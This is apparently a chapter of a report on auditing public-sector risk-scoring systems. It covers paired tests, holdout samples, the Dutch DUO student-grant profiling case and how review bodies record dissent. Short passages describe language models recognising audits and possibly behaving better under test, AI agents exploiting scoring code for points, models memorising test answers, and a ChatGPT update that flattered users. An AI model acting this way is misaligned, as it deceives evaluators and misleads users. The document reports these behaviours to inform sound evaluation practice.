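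The practical reply is that a tester who changes a name should claim only to have measured the effect of that name. In the invented city, gender is a field in a file, so a tester can show that the model picks more people when the field is set to "woman" without needing a theory of gender. That is usually what someone who alleges direct use of a protected trait wants to know.

But the objection remains strong against concluding that a system is fair because the paired test found nothing. In Rotterdam, someone who holds everything else fixed could say that parenthood hardly mattered, with a factor of 1.09. A single mother could reply that her past relationship and her money problems are part of being a single mother, and that 1.7 is closer to what happened to people like her. Choosing between the figures means deciding which differences a city may hold against someone. A tester can report both,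 but the whole review body, including the recipients, should make that choice.

### Systems that notice the test

A model that recognises an audit might behave better than usual. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests that the models had received earlier and asked what the requests were for. When a request was to rank four copies of one application under different names, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They did so 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality, and never when there was just one application.

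The models ranked the four copies equally every time, even when the copies differed only in a hobby. A tie is the sensible answer to identical applications, so this result does not prove that the models were hiding a preference. It does mean that side-by-side tests of identical files reveal very little. Testers do better to submit each version separately, in the same format as real cases and mixed in with them.

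The invented city's model only adds up information about recipients and cannot detect a test, but its vendor could notice one if 800 unusual files arrived in one afternoon. This is another reason for the critics to keep the pairs and for the tester to run them on a sealed copy of the version in use.

### The person who acts on the score

A test of the model covers only the model's output. In Rotterdam, a high score could lead to a check of bank statements or to a home visit, where investigators reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes. If investigators visited migrants and sent letters to everyone else, Lighthouse Reports' test could not have detected the difference. Staff can also correct a model's bias or add their own, like the bias Amsterdam found in its caseworkers' decisions.

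The original method still works on people. The invented city could give its caseworkers matched files with the same score but different names, and count how often they stop the payments. Caseworkers are more likely than a scoring model to behave differently if they know about the test, so the files would have to look like ordinary work. The city would also need to agree with staff beforehand that such tests will happen from time to time. No real recipient should lose money because of a test.

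## Holdout evaluation

Matched pairs can show that a model or a caseworker treats women differently from men, but not how often either is wrong. Measuring that requires a holdout, which is part of the data, or some of the people, kept away from the system. A holdout can be test data, which are records the developer has never seen and a tester can use to check the finished model on cases it did not learn from. It can also be a comparison group of people for whom the deployer switches the system off, or whom it picks at random, so that researchers can compare their results with everyone else's.

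Test data can settle a dispute about accuracy. If the invented city's vendor promises that 40% of the people its model picks no longer qualify for their benefit, a tester can run the model on sealed records and count how many of those it picks don't qualify. Test data also guard against false discoveries. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, searched for groups of students whom a fraud-detection rule treated unequally. Software that searches for the most unequal group will find one even in random noise, so they ran the search on 80% of the students and checked the result on the other 20%, where the differences appeared again. The rule had classed 50% of the students in one group as high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two.

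Accurate scores may still do no good if caseworkers ignore them or if the resulting letter frightens people into giving up a benefit they are entitled to. Settling a dispute about these effects requires a comparison group. In their admissions experiment, for example, Lee and colleagues randomized which of two scores an officer saw, so any consistent difference in admissions had to come from the score. Researchers also have to measure the right outcome. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT after users in a trial had liked it.

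### Errors that nobody records

The invented city learns whether people still qualify only if it re-examines them, just as a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcomes, or labels, exist only for the people the system selected. Each year the city doesn't check 18,000 of its 20,000 recipients. If the model doesn't select someone who no longer qualifies, the city has no record of the mistake, so finding no such cases wouldn't show that there were none.

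The selected cases then become the training data for the next model. Suppose 10,000 of the city's recipients live north of the river and 10,000 live south of it, and 15% on each side no longer qualify. In the past, caseworkers by chance made 1,500 of their 2,000 yearly checks in the north, so they found 225 errors there and 75 in the south. A vendor that counts everyone without a recorded error as eligible will conclude that northerners are three times as likely to be ineligible. If the city divides next year's checks in that proportion, it will find 225 and 75 errors again, and the figures will seem to confirm the model. The damage could be greater if the city checks the people the model ranks as most likely to be ineligible, because nearly every check could then be in the north, leaving almost no recent records from the south.

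A more careful vendor would train the model only on people the city had checked. In this example that gives the right answer, 15% on both sides, but only if the caseworkers chose whom to check at random within each side. If they visited northerners routinely and southerners only after a tip-off, the southerners would look less honest than they are.

A random sample breaks the feedback loop between past and future investigations because neither the model's scores nor the caseworkers' habits affect who is in it. The Rotterdam commission recommended random samples for this reason. Test data also need to come from a random sample, because sealed records of past investigations have the same selection bias as the investigations themselves, even if the vendor has never seen them.

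### A random 500

The invented city could keep doing 2,000 re-examinations a year and choose 500 of them at random from all its recipients. Suppose caseworkers find errors in 75 of these cases, or 15%, meaning that the person no longer qualifies. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/500) = 0.031.

The true rate is therefore probably between 12% and 18%, or roughly 2,400 to 3,600 people. The city could not have learned this from the model's own picks. Even if 40% of the other 1,500 people no longer qualify, that is only 600 of about 3,000 errors, so a model much better than chance still misses most of them.

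The sample is less useful for small groups. The claimant in the invented city thinks the model picked her because her file lists a second adult at her address. Suppose 60 of the 500 have such an entry, and nine of them (15%) no longer qualify. The margin of error is about nine points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 24%. These 60 cases are enough to contradict a vendor who says a third of these people no longer qualify, but not one who says a fifth.

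To get the margin down to three points, the city would need about 540 people with this entry. Only 12% of recipients have it, so an ordinary random sample would need about 4,500 people. The city could instead oversample, drawing the 540 directly from the 2,400 people who have the entry. Suppose it draws 540 people with the entry and 440 without, and finds errors in 24% and 14% of them. The rate for all 980 is 19.5%, which is too high because people with the entry are overrepresented. To correct the overall rate, the city must weight each group by its real share, which gives 0.12 × 24% + 0.88 × 14% = 15.2%.

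Caseworkers should not know which files the city drew at random and which the model picked. If they know, they may look harder at the model's picks and find more errors there for that reason alone.

Re-examining a random sample also means the city finds fewer errors. If a third of the last 500 people on the model's list no longer qualify, re-examining them instead would uncover about 167 errors. The random 500 uncovers 75, so the city misses about 90 errors a year.

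### The Dutch student grants

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, drew random samples, but they were too small to answer the most important question. Students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a simple rule, without machine learning, to help decide whose address to check. The rule gave each student a score from 0 to 180, based mainly on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. A young vocational student who lived very close to her parents would score high. Caseworkers then reviewed the scores and chose whom to investigate.

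In 2023 journalists asked lawyers about the students they had defended against DUO, and 367 of the 376 had a migration background. The education minister suspended the rule. DUO hired Algorithm Audit, the foundation that had convened the Rotterdam commission, to look for bias.

The labels in the audit data were selective. DUO had established whether students were misusing the grant for only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the 2014 and 2019 data, and caseworkers had picked those students for a check. Holstege and colleagues therefore compared how often the rule classed different groups of students as high risk, and did not try to measure how often it was wrong.

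DUO drew random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017 to estimate the total amount of misuse, and Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used them to test the rule. DUO found misuse in 3.6% of cases in the first sample and 3.8% in the second. When caseworkers used the scores to choose students, DUO found misuse about ten times as often, in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019.

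That supports DUO's method, but the comparison covers the rule and the caseworkers together, so it does not show how much the rule contributed. The comparison also relies on DUO's own findings of misuse. Students won one in four of the court cases about these grants, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

The samples gave the rule only weak support. Algorithm Audit found no adequate evidence that age was related to misuse. Type of education was related to misuse in 2014 but not in 2017. Distance from the parents' home was a better predictor, at least for some of the distances DUO used. A rate of 3.6% among 387 students is about 14 cases, so a larger sample might have changed any of these results. For years, DUO had scored vocational students as riskier without good evidence of whether they were.

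#### The magnifying glass

The first report could not measure bias by migration background because the national statistics office had not yet supplied the data. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) followed three months later. In 2014, the share of students with a non-European migration background grew at every stage:

| Students in 2014 | Share with a non-European migration background |
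|---|---|
| All who received the grant | 22% |
| Classed as high risk by the rule | 36% |
| Selected for a check by caseworkers | 63% |
| Found to have misused the grant | 86% |

Algorithm Audit concludes that these data cannot show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often, although an official who saw only the last row might well conclude that they did. The addendum's figures imply that DUO found misuse in about 60% of its visits to these students and about 17% of its visits to everyone else. But the visited groups differed, since about two in five of the other students whom caseworkers selected had a low risk score, compared with fewer than one in ten of those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit also describes a magnifying-glass effect, in which DUO found more misuse in the group it checked more.

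If the random sample mirrored the population, it was too small to settle this. It would have included only about 85 students with a non-European background, of whom about three would have misused the grant at the average rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misuse rates of 3% and 6%, DUO would have needed to check about 750 students from each group. The total of 1,500 checks is about half the number it carried out in 2014 anyway.

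The auditors could show one injustice without knowing the true rates. Students with a non-European background were three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a visit that found nothing. Appeals did not reveal this disparity. Most students who objected to DUO's decisions had a non-European background, but DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin.

The government apologised in March 2024 and set aside €61 million for compensation. In October a district court annulled one of DUO's decisions because a discriminatory profile had led to the student's selection, according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024). The following month, the minister announced that DUO would reverse all decisions that resulted from the system.

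### How many people to leave out

In medicine, a system that works well can also bias the data used to retrain it. Aspirin can lower the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. If a risk score helps doctors find the women at highest risk, many of those women will take aspirin and stay healthy. A score retrained on their records will underestimate how dangerous the warning signs are, and doctors who follow it may not treat women who need aspirin.

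Something similar could happen in the invented city. If a caseworker corrects an error in someone's file, that person will probably pass next year's check. A model retrained on that check would underrate whatever led to the person's selection. This bias is in the opposite direction to the one in the north of the city, and the vendor can't tell which is larger without a random sample.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing some patients at random and not calculating a score for them. Doctors treat these patients according to ordinary good practice, and the developer trains the next score on their records. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute, because the score influenced who went untreated.

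A large holdout makes the next score more accurate, but more patients have to go without one. Let N be the number of patients, n the number held out, k₁ the average cost per patient without a score, and k₂(n) the average cost per patient with a score trained on n people. The total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

The best holdout is the one that makes this total smallest. At that point, holding out one more patient costs as much as everyone else gains from the improved score. If the cost of an inaccurate score shrinks in proportion to 1/n, we can write k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the cost with a perfectly trained score and a measures how much is lost with little data. The total is then smallest at

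n = √(aN/(k₁ − c)).

A population four times as large therefore needs a holdout only twice as large.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a real pre-eclampsia score, assuming 400,000 pregnancies over five years. The best holdout size was 10,271 women, or 2.6% (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how the score improves with more data, gave 13,313. The expected number of cases was nearly the same for both sizes, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. The researchers advise choosing a holdout that is somewhat too large, because outcomes can worsen faster when it is too small. They lacked the original patient data, so they used artificial records to estimate how quickly the score improves, and these figures are best read as an illustration.

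The formula would be harder to use in a welfare office. The pre-eclampsia study counted cases of one disease, while the invented city would have to decide how many missed errors are as bad as one needless re-examination. The vendor, the welfare department and the recipients would give different answers. The formula also minimises total cost, so the resulting holdout set may be too small to show how the model treats a minority.

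### Keeping the test data sealed

Whoever holds the test data can help a model pass, so the vendor should not hold it. The welfare department would not be much better, because it chose the model and would be embarrassed if the model failed. In the invented city, the tester could keep the data on behalf of the independent critics, run the vendor's model on a secure computer and report only the results.

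Part of the DUO investigation worked in a similar way. The statistics office kept the data on students' origins and gave the auditors only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten and excluding groups smaller than ten. This protected the students, but it delayed the main finding and ruled out any analysis of individual cases.

Test data also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of a model, each of which is right 85% of the time, and the tester scores them on the same 500 cases. Each score will typically be off by about 1.6 points by chance. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will score about 88% on average, and the vendor can advertise that figure even though no version is better than the others. The tester can slow this loss of reliability by limiting the number of submissions and reporting only whether a version passed. The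 city's random sample helps too, because each year's 500 cases can become the new test data while the previous year's go to the vendor for training.

Newer language models may also have learned a test's answers from their training data. For example, a tester might ask models to solve a research problem that people have solved but whose solution they have not yet published. After the solution is published, a newer model may already know it. If that model does better than older ones, nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from invention and how much from memory. Once the solution enters the training data, the tester needs another problem with an unpublished solution.

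Testers of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, need to protect the scoring code as carefully as the answers. An agent might find the code and use the scoring rules to aim for points without doing the task well.

Comparison groups can also be contaminated. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that doctors treat held-out patients as if the score did not exist, but doctors who use it every day may learn which kinds of patients score high and apply that knowledge to everyone. One solution is to have different doctors treat the two groups. The invented city could do the same with caseworkers if it wanted to know how its office would work without the model.

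### Is it fair?

Patients in a holdout go without the score, so they lose out if it works. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that these patients still get ordinary care, and that without a holdout everyone ends up with a less accurate score. This is persuasive for conditions that doctors usually recognise anyway, such as tooth decay. It is less persuasive where a missed case could be fatal, because the holdout patients take on a risk so that later patients can benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in some settings leaving out even one person may be unacceptable, and that doctors must then make do with a worse score. The objection to holdouts is weakest when a system is new, because nobody yet knows whether it helps. A deployer that wants a comparison group should therefore set one up at launch.

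In welfare, people more often object to being picked. According to Amnesty International, DUO's investigators could visit students' homes unannounced and question people in the neighbourhood. DUO could fine students as well as reclaim the money, under a law that had lowered its burden of proof. It seems wrong to put someone through this if nobody suspects her, but a risk score is not real suspicion either. Amnesty International points out that such systems select people without any concrete sign that they personally have done wrong.

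The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a Dutch state commission on discrimination, wants the government to stop profiling people and instead check them at random or check everyone. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*, the commission argues that random or universal checks carry less risk of discrimination, are easier to explain, and spare the government the cost of compensating people later. An agency that still wants to use profiling should first have to show that it is necessary and proportionate.

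In 2014, DUO visited 2,810 students and found misuse in 1,240 cases. At a misuse rate of 3.6%, the same number of random visits would have found about 100 cases, and the number of visits that found nothing would have risen from 1,570 to about 2,700. If misuse was equally common in all groups, students with a non-European background would have received about 600 of the visits that found nothing, instead of about 710. Random checks would have spread these visits evenly among students, but mostly by increasing the number for everyone else from about 860 to about 2,100.

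The commission's argument still stands despite these figures, because equal treatment matters even if it does not reduce the total burden, and DUO later had to reverse its decisions anyway. But the figures suggest that an agency should make its checks milder before it makes them random. The invented city could ask for documents by post, say in the letter that it drew the name by lot, and keep paying the benefit until the check is over. It could also consider a small payment to people who cooperate with a re-examination, as El Aazani and colleagues suggest, within the limits of benefit rules.

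Oversampling a small group subjects its members to more checks. If the city draws 540 of the 2,400 people with a second adult on file and 440 of the other 17,600, the chance of a random check is 22.5% in the first group and 2.5% in the second. If the small group were refugees, the city would check them nine times as often as everyone else to find out whether its model was unfair to them. It could instead spread the 540 checks over several years or accept a wider margin of error. The recipients on the review body should have a say in this decision, because people like them would undergo the extra checks.

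DUO is now developing a new system, and the education minister has promised an independent review before its launch. The reviewers may have better evidence than the auditors had in 2024. In 2023, then-minister Robbert Dijkgraaf ordered DUO to select students for checks only at random until further notice, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*. If DUO recorded the results of those checks, the reviewers could use them to test the new system on students whom no profile had selected.

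## How minority reports are recorded

Members of a review body can have good evidence and still disagree about what it means. The invented city's random sample, for example, included only 60 people with a second adult on file. Some members will conclude from the results for those 60 that the entry is worthless as a warning sign, and others that 60 cases are too few to tell. If they vote five to two to let the model keep using the entry, the body has to decide what to do with the view of the other two.

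A minority report records a dissenter's view and reasons in writing. It is mostly useful to people who were absent from the discussion, such as a claimant who wants to raise the same point or an auditor who asks years later which side was right. The kinds of report that are most informative for these readers also tend to require the most from the dissenter.

| Form of record | What a later reader can learn | What it costs the dissenter |
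|---|---|---|
| Consensus text with no dissent shown | The compromise, but not who gave way or why | No exposure, but she seems to support a view she may reject |
| Vote count only | How close the decision was | Little exposure, but nobody sees her reasons |
| Unattributed minority view inside the decision | The opposing reasons, but not whose they are | Some risk that insiders guess, and no credit if she was right |
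| Signed separate opinion | The reasons, the author and, over several cases, her track record | Time, strained relations and possible retaliation |
| Formal dissent that someone senior must answer | The reasons and the reply to them | The most time, and exposure to the person she is contradicting |

### One text, or an unnamed minority

The Rotterdam commission published a single agreed text, in which El Aazani and colleagues warn that its statements need not match the opinion of any member. The warning is honest, and it probably helped the members agree on a list of variables. But the commission wrote for other cities, and a city that wants to use age in its model cannot tell whether all five members were comfortable with that or two of them shared the Amsterdam council's view that it was discriminatory. Even a vote count next to each variable would have shown the city where to be careful.

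Meta's Oversight Board publishes minority views without naming the members who hold them. Under its charter, a panel that can't reach consensus "may" include the reasons for the divergence in its decision, but under its bylaws the decision "will" include any concurring or dissenting viewpoints. The charter prevails if the two conflict, so a majority could try to rely on it to leave out a dissent, but the dissenter would have a good answer, since a rule that requires what the charter permits does not conflict with it. Minorities have less protection in the Board's general advice on Meta's policies, where the lead drafter only has to aim to reflect "significant" minority viewpoints under the Board's rulebook.

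At the Oversight Board, one panellist writes the draft, and all the others must approve it before the rest of the Board sees it, so the dissenters can check how the majority has described their view. They cannot publish their own version, because the Board's bylaws require members to keep deliberations confidential and comment on decisions only through joint statements.

In the Board's best-known decision, from May 2021, a reader can follow both the majority's and the minority's arguments without knowing who made them. The case concerned Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump's account, not an automated system. The Board upheld the suspension but objected to its indefinite length. A minority would also have found that Trump's posts broke the rule against inciting violence, and thought that his conduct on the platform before the 2020 election should count when judging the penalty.

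Some lawyers dislike this anonymity. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, complained that nobody could tell who had written one of the Board's decisions, which referred to an unnamed minority. The objection has some force, because a minority on a panel of five is one or two people, and outsiders cannot follow a member from case to case to see whether her warnings come true.

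That loss is greater when a dispute is about software, because a dissent about an automated filter may contain a prediction that can be tested, for example that the filter will remove too many harmless posts in one dialect, whereas nobody can prove a dissent about the meaning of a post right or wrong. The Board's staff already assess the harms a decision might cause and review that assessment afterwards. They could test the minority's predictions at the same time, though the rulebook does not require them to.

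### Intelligence estimates

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint judgement of American intelligence agencies on a question such as whether a country is building nuclear weapons. A senior officer drafts it, representatives of the agencies review the draft together, and the heads of the agencies approve the final text. An agency that cannot accept a judgement can have its own view printed in the estimate under its own name. Individual analysts are less visible, so most of any criticism falls on the agency.

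In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, most agencies judged that the country had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. They relied partly on its attempts to buy aluminium tubes that could be used in centrifuges to enrich uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence was inadequate to support that judgement. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, agreed that the programme had restarted but thought the tubes were probably for something else. After the invasion, inspectors found no revived programme.

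The dissents did not prevent the war, but they let later investigators see that the State Department's bureau had read the same evidence more cautiously, and why. The public learned much less from an unclassified paper released that month, which mentioned only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons and did not reveal that the centrifuge specialists were among them. Dissents are easily lost in summaries, which are all that most people read.

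### A dissent that someone has to answer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, allows its employees to challenge a position that the agency has already adopted. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out the procedure, which the agency revised in March 2026 to make it faster. In the 2023 version, a dissent goes through six steps:

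1. The employee discusses the disagreement with managers. If that fails, she files a form describing the agency's position, her own view, what may happen if the agency does not adopt it, and the alternatives she proposes. She also rates the urgency, safety significance and complexity of the issue.
2. A programme manager screens the form, with a target of 10 business days, and may try to settle the matter informally.
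3. A panel, normally of three experts, reviews the dissent. One of them comes from the employee's own list, if she supplied one. Panel members should have no authority over her and, as far as possible, no part in the disputed position.
4. The panel writes a short summary of the issues and seeks her agreement to it, which makes it harder to answer an easier question than the one she asked. It then reports in enough detail for an independent reader to follow its reasoning.
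5. A senior manager, usually the director of the office responsible, decides and sends her the reasons. The panel's report does not bind the director.
6. She can appeal to the agency's top official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. The director must submit a written statement on the contested points. The appeal decision is final.

The employee can work on all this during paid hours, but she still has to carry out the decision she opposes. Contractors may file a dissent but not an appeal. That would be a weakness in a similar scheme for AI, because an outside vendor's staff may know the system best.

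The NRC keeps the case file for 30 years. The employee can ask for it to be published, with or without her name, and managers decide. One published file concerns GSI-191, a safety issue about debris that could block a reactor's emergency cooling. The released package (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2010) includes the memo setting up the panel and the director's one-page statement on the appeal, with dates and names. A duty to answer produces a reply that later readers can judge, but it does not guarantee that the reply will be thorough.

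If an employee has filed a dissent about a document, the agency also requires the case file to accompany that document when it goes to the commissioners. A similar rule would have helped readers of the Iraq paper.

Dissenters sometimes win over the panel. In 2017, NRC inspectors recorded five violations at the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska, and an employee objected. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*, the panel agreed that the agency had penalised the plant without justification. This dissenter thought the agency had been too strict, so a channel for dissent does not always favour caution.

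### Does dissent improve decisions?

In *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006), one of the larger experiments on this question, 135 groups of three people chose among four job candidates. The researchers used a design called a hidden profile, in which they divide the information so that a group can identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members know. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started divided succeeded more often, even if every member's first choice was wrong, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively. They did better still when one member had favoured the best candidate from the start.

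This result is encouraging for review bodies because it suggests that a dissenter can be useful without being right. Groups tend to look for information that supports their favourite option. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that real disagreement did more to prevent this than asking one member to play devil's advocate. They studied 201 employees and managers, again in groups of three. They varied whether the members really disagreed and whether the group used a devil's advocate, and then looked at what further information the groups sought.

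The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether the same arguments affect people differently when they come from a devil's advocate instead of a sincere dissenter. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant considered how much compensation to award and read what seemed to be other group members' arguments, which the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant on a low sum. In some groups another member, person B, argued for a high one. Participants learned either that this was B's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's words were identical in both cases. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. The devil's advocate mainly prompted them to think of more support for the view they already held.

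In a second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of solutions that groups produced, and varied whether the group knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. Groups with a genuine dissenter did better than groups with any version of the devil's advocate. A plausible explanation, from an interview in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

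A devil's advocate may still be better than no dissenter. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that devil's advocates improved decisions compared with following an expert's recommendation. The groups in these studies were also small and temporary, and the hidden-profile task had a correct answer, unlike a dispute over whether a welfare model should use age.

These findings are awkward for the independent critics in the invented city, whose job is to look for faults. The other members may spend the meeting collecting reasons to ignore the critics if they think the critics object because it is their job. The city should therefore appoint critics who have real doubts about scoring people, and the critics should say so when they find nothing wrong.

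The experiments also looked at disagreement during a discussion, while a minority report comes at the end of one. They are better evidence for choosing members who disagree than for publishing the minority's reasons. Publishing could help indirectly, because a member who expects to publish her reasons will prepare them better and the majority will have to think of a reply. This is reasonable to expect, but none of these studies tested it.

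### Three warnings about AI

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and within days began to withdraw the update because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In an account published in May, OpenAI said that its standard tests and user trial had gone well, but some expert testers had felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It released the update on the basis of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

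The testers lost because they had only a feeling to set against the other side's data. A form with a question about missing evidence might have changed the discussion, because the obvious answer was a test for flattery.

OpenAI's council of outside experts on well-being objected much more clearly. OpenAI introduced the council in October 2025, and hours later its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relies on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that the members unanimously opposed the plan when the company briefed them in January 2026. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the restrictions. One member referred to users who had died by suicide after forming close bonds with the chatbot, and warned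 of a "sexy suicide coach".

The company had already told the council that it would go ahead, but in early March it postponed the launch indefinitely. It said the feature was still coming, but that it wanted to work on other products first and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay. One problem was that its system for estimating users' ages had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. The council may have influenced the delay, but the public can't tell, because it knows of the objection only through a leak. The leak revealed one memorable phrase and the gist of two arguments, but not the council's evidence, the conditions under which it might have agreed, or any reply from the company.

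*Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes the third dissenter. The US Department of Veterans Affairs took him on in October 2020, on a government fellowship, to help shorten the wait for disability benefits. The department had an AI tool for processing claims that was supposed to save three to five days per decision and $1.5 million in labour. He tested it, found wrong predictions and told his supervisor in March 2021. A larger analysis of 716,000 claims showed that the tool slowed decisions by five days on average and by nine weeks in complicated cases.

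In April he published a blog post about the problems, with the department's approval. The department then reintroduced the tool in a new version with the same underlying classifier. He complained to the chief technology officer in May. In July the department withdrew the tool because it probably did not reduce waiting times, which he had been arguing since March. The day before, the chief technology officer had recommended ending his contract. The department removed him on 7 July, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

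A board that hears federal employees' appeals dismissed his whistleblower case for lack of jurisdiction. On 22 September 2026 a federal appeals court reversed that decision because it found his allegations detailed and well supported enough for the case to proceed. It took him more than five years to win the right to have his complaint heard, although he was proved right about the tool within four months. The court has not decided whether the department retaliated against him.

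### A record that someone can check

None of the three warnings led to a document in which the people in charge had to respond to the dissenters' reasons. A usable record can fit on a page or two. This example records the invented dispute over the second adult on file.

| Part of the record | Entry for the invented city |
|---|---|
| Decision | The model may keep using the entry "second adult at this address" for another year. Five for, two against. |
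| Claim | The entry does not help to find people who no longer qualify, so it should not raise anyone's score. |
| Evidence relied on | In the random sample of 500, 9 of the 60 people with the entry no longer qualified (15%), as did 66 of the 440 others (15%). |
| Evidence asked for and refused | How much the entry adds to a score: the vendor refused, citing trade secrecy. When the city last updated each entry: the welfare department said this would take too long to find out. |
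| What would change the dissenters' minds | A random sample of 540 people with the entry, of whom at least 20% no longer qualify. |
| Action sought | Stop using the entry until the city has that sample. |
| Majority's reply | With only 60 cases, the true rate could be as high as 24%. Removing the entry might make the model worse, and a re-examination does not by itself stop anyone's payments. |
| Date for checking | 1 December next year. The tester will publish the result beside this record. |

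The dissenters write everything except the decision and the reply, so the majority cannot replace their argument with a weaker one. The entry on refused evidence protects the dissenters from being accused of having only a hunch. The next review body can also use it to see what to ask for and who is likely to refuse.

Dissenters who state in advance what would change their minds commit themselves to a fair test. If the true rate is 15%, a sample of 540 will reach 20% by chance only about one time in a thousand. If the true rate is 24%, the sample will almost always reach 20%. If the city draws the sample and finds that 24% of the people with the entry no longer qualify, the dissenters were wrong, and the record shows that too. Over several years, readers would learn whose warnings to take seriously and whether a particular critic objects to everything.

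Some disagreements will not fit this test. A recipient who opposes scoring people at all should write that no result would change her mind. This is a legitimate answer, and the majority will know from it that more testing will not settle the matter. The date for checking could then be the day of the city council's next vote on renewing the vendor's contract.

### Authority, delay and exposure

Many institutions prefer not to publish their internal disagreements. The EU Court of Justice publishes a single judgement with no dissents and no vote count, while judges at the European Court of Human Rights may attach separate opinions. Defenders of the EU practice say that it gives rulings more weight and protects judges whose governments decide whether to reappoint them. The second reason seems stronger, but it supports non-renewable terms as much as it supports secrecy.

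A visible split is riskier for an advisory body than for a court. The invented city's welfare department could ignore a five-to-two recommendation and quote the two dissenters. The city can limit this risk by requiring the department to respond to the majority and the minority separately. Hiding the split is also risky, because a dissent may leak, as one did at OpenAI, and the person who leaks it chooses the form in which the public sees it.

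The complaint about delay is better supported. The NRC's 2023 targets allowed 135 business days for a first decision and 77 for an appeal, together most of a year. In Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said the process had been slow and many of the issues were not very important for safety. The agency now aims to finish the first stage in 11 to 21 business days. It ranks each dissent by its importance for safety, checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue, and has the assigned staff work on nothing else.

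In two pilots, the new approach took an average of 7.5 business days. Both pilots handled objections to draft documents, which have a separate procedure that used to take 59 days, so the results provide little evidence about challenges to settled positions. King expects no loss of thoroughness. Full-time staff will certainly work faster, but the old targets gave the panel alone 75 business days to write its report, and some disputes need evidence that takes time to collect. Employees use the two procedures at most about ten times a year, among thousands of decisions, so the total delay was never large.

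A minority report need not delay anything, because the majority's decision can take effect at once. The dissenters can then have two weeks to write, with two more for the reply, while the evidence arrives later. Whether a dissent should also be able to pause a system is a question about halt power.

Protecting the people who dissent is harder. The NRC forbids reprisals, bars managers from marking down dissenters in their appraisals, and lets employees file through a manager who withholds their names from the other participants, but many staff were still afraid. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, reports that in a 2015 survey only 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone who had met a negative reaction within the past year. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear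 Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* adds that only 15% would be willing to use the differing-opinion programme to raise a safety concern. Lochbaum worked for the same organisation, which campaigns on nuclear safety, but the figures come from surveys of NRC staff.

There is much less data on employees who actually filed a dissent. Every respondent to a 2016 survey of these employees reported negative consequences, but Lochbaum acknowledges that there may have been only one respondent. The study that collected the surveys, by the programme's former manager, found that there may have been five reports of reprisal in three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* stressed that the study was "not a consensus product", but the agency acted on seven of its nine recommendations. In June 2025, former commissioners,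 managers and staff met to discuss the agency's culture, and improving the handling of differing opinions was still on the agenda (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025).

A ban on retaliation gives a dissenter little protection if she has to prove why her manager acted, as the man at Veterans Affairs is still trying to do. It is safer to take the decision away from the manager. The Oversight Board's rules do this by barring the removal of members for their content decisions, and under its bylaws, members who have fulfilled their contracts are renewed automatically. Amsterdam's new advisory council lacks such protection, so it would be a poor place to introduce signed dissents.

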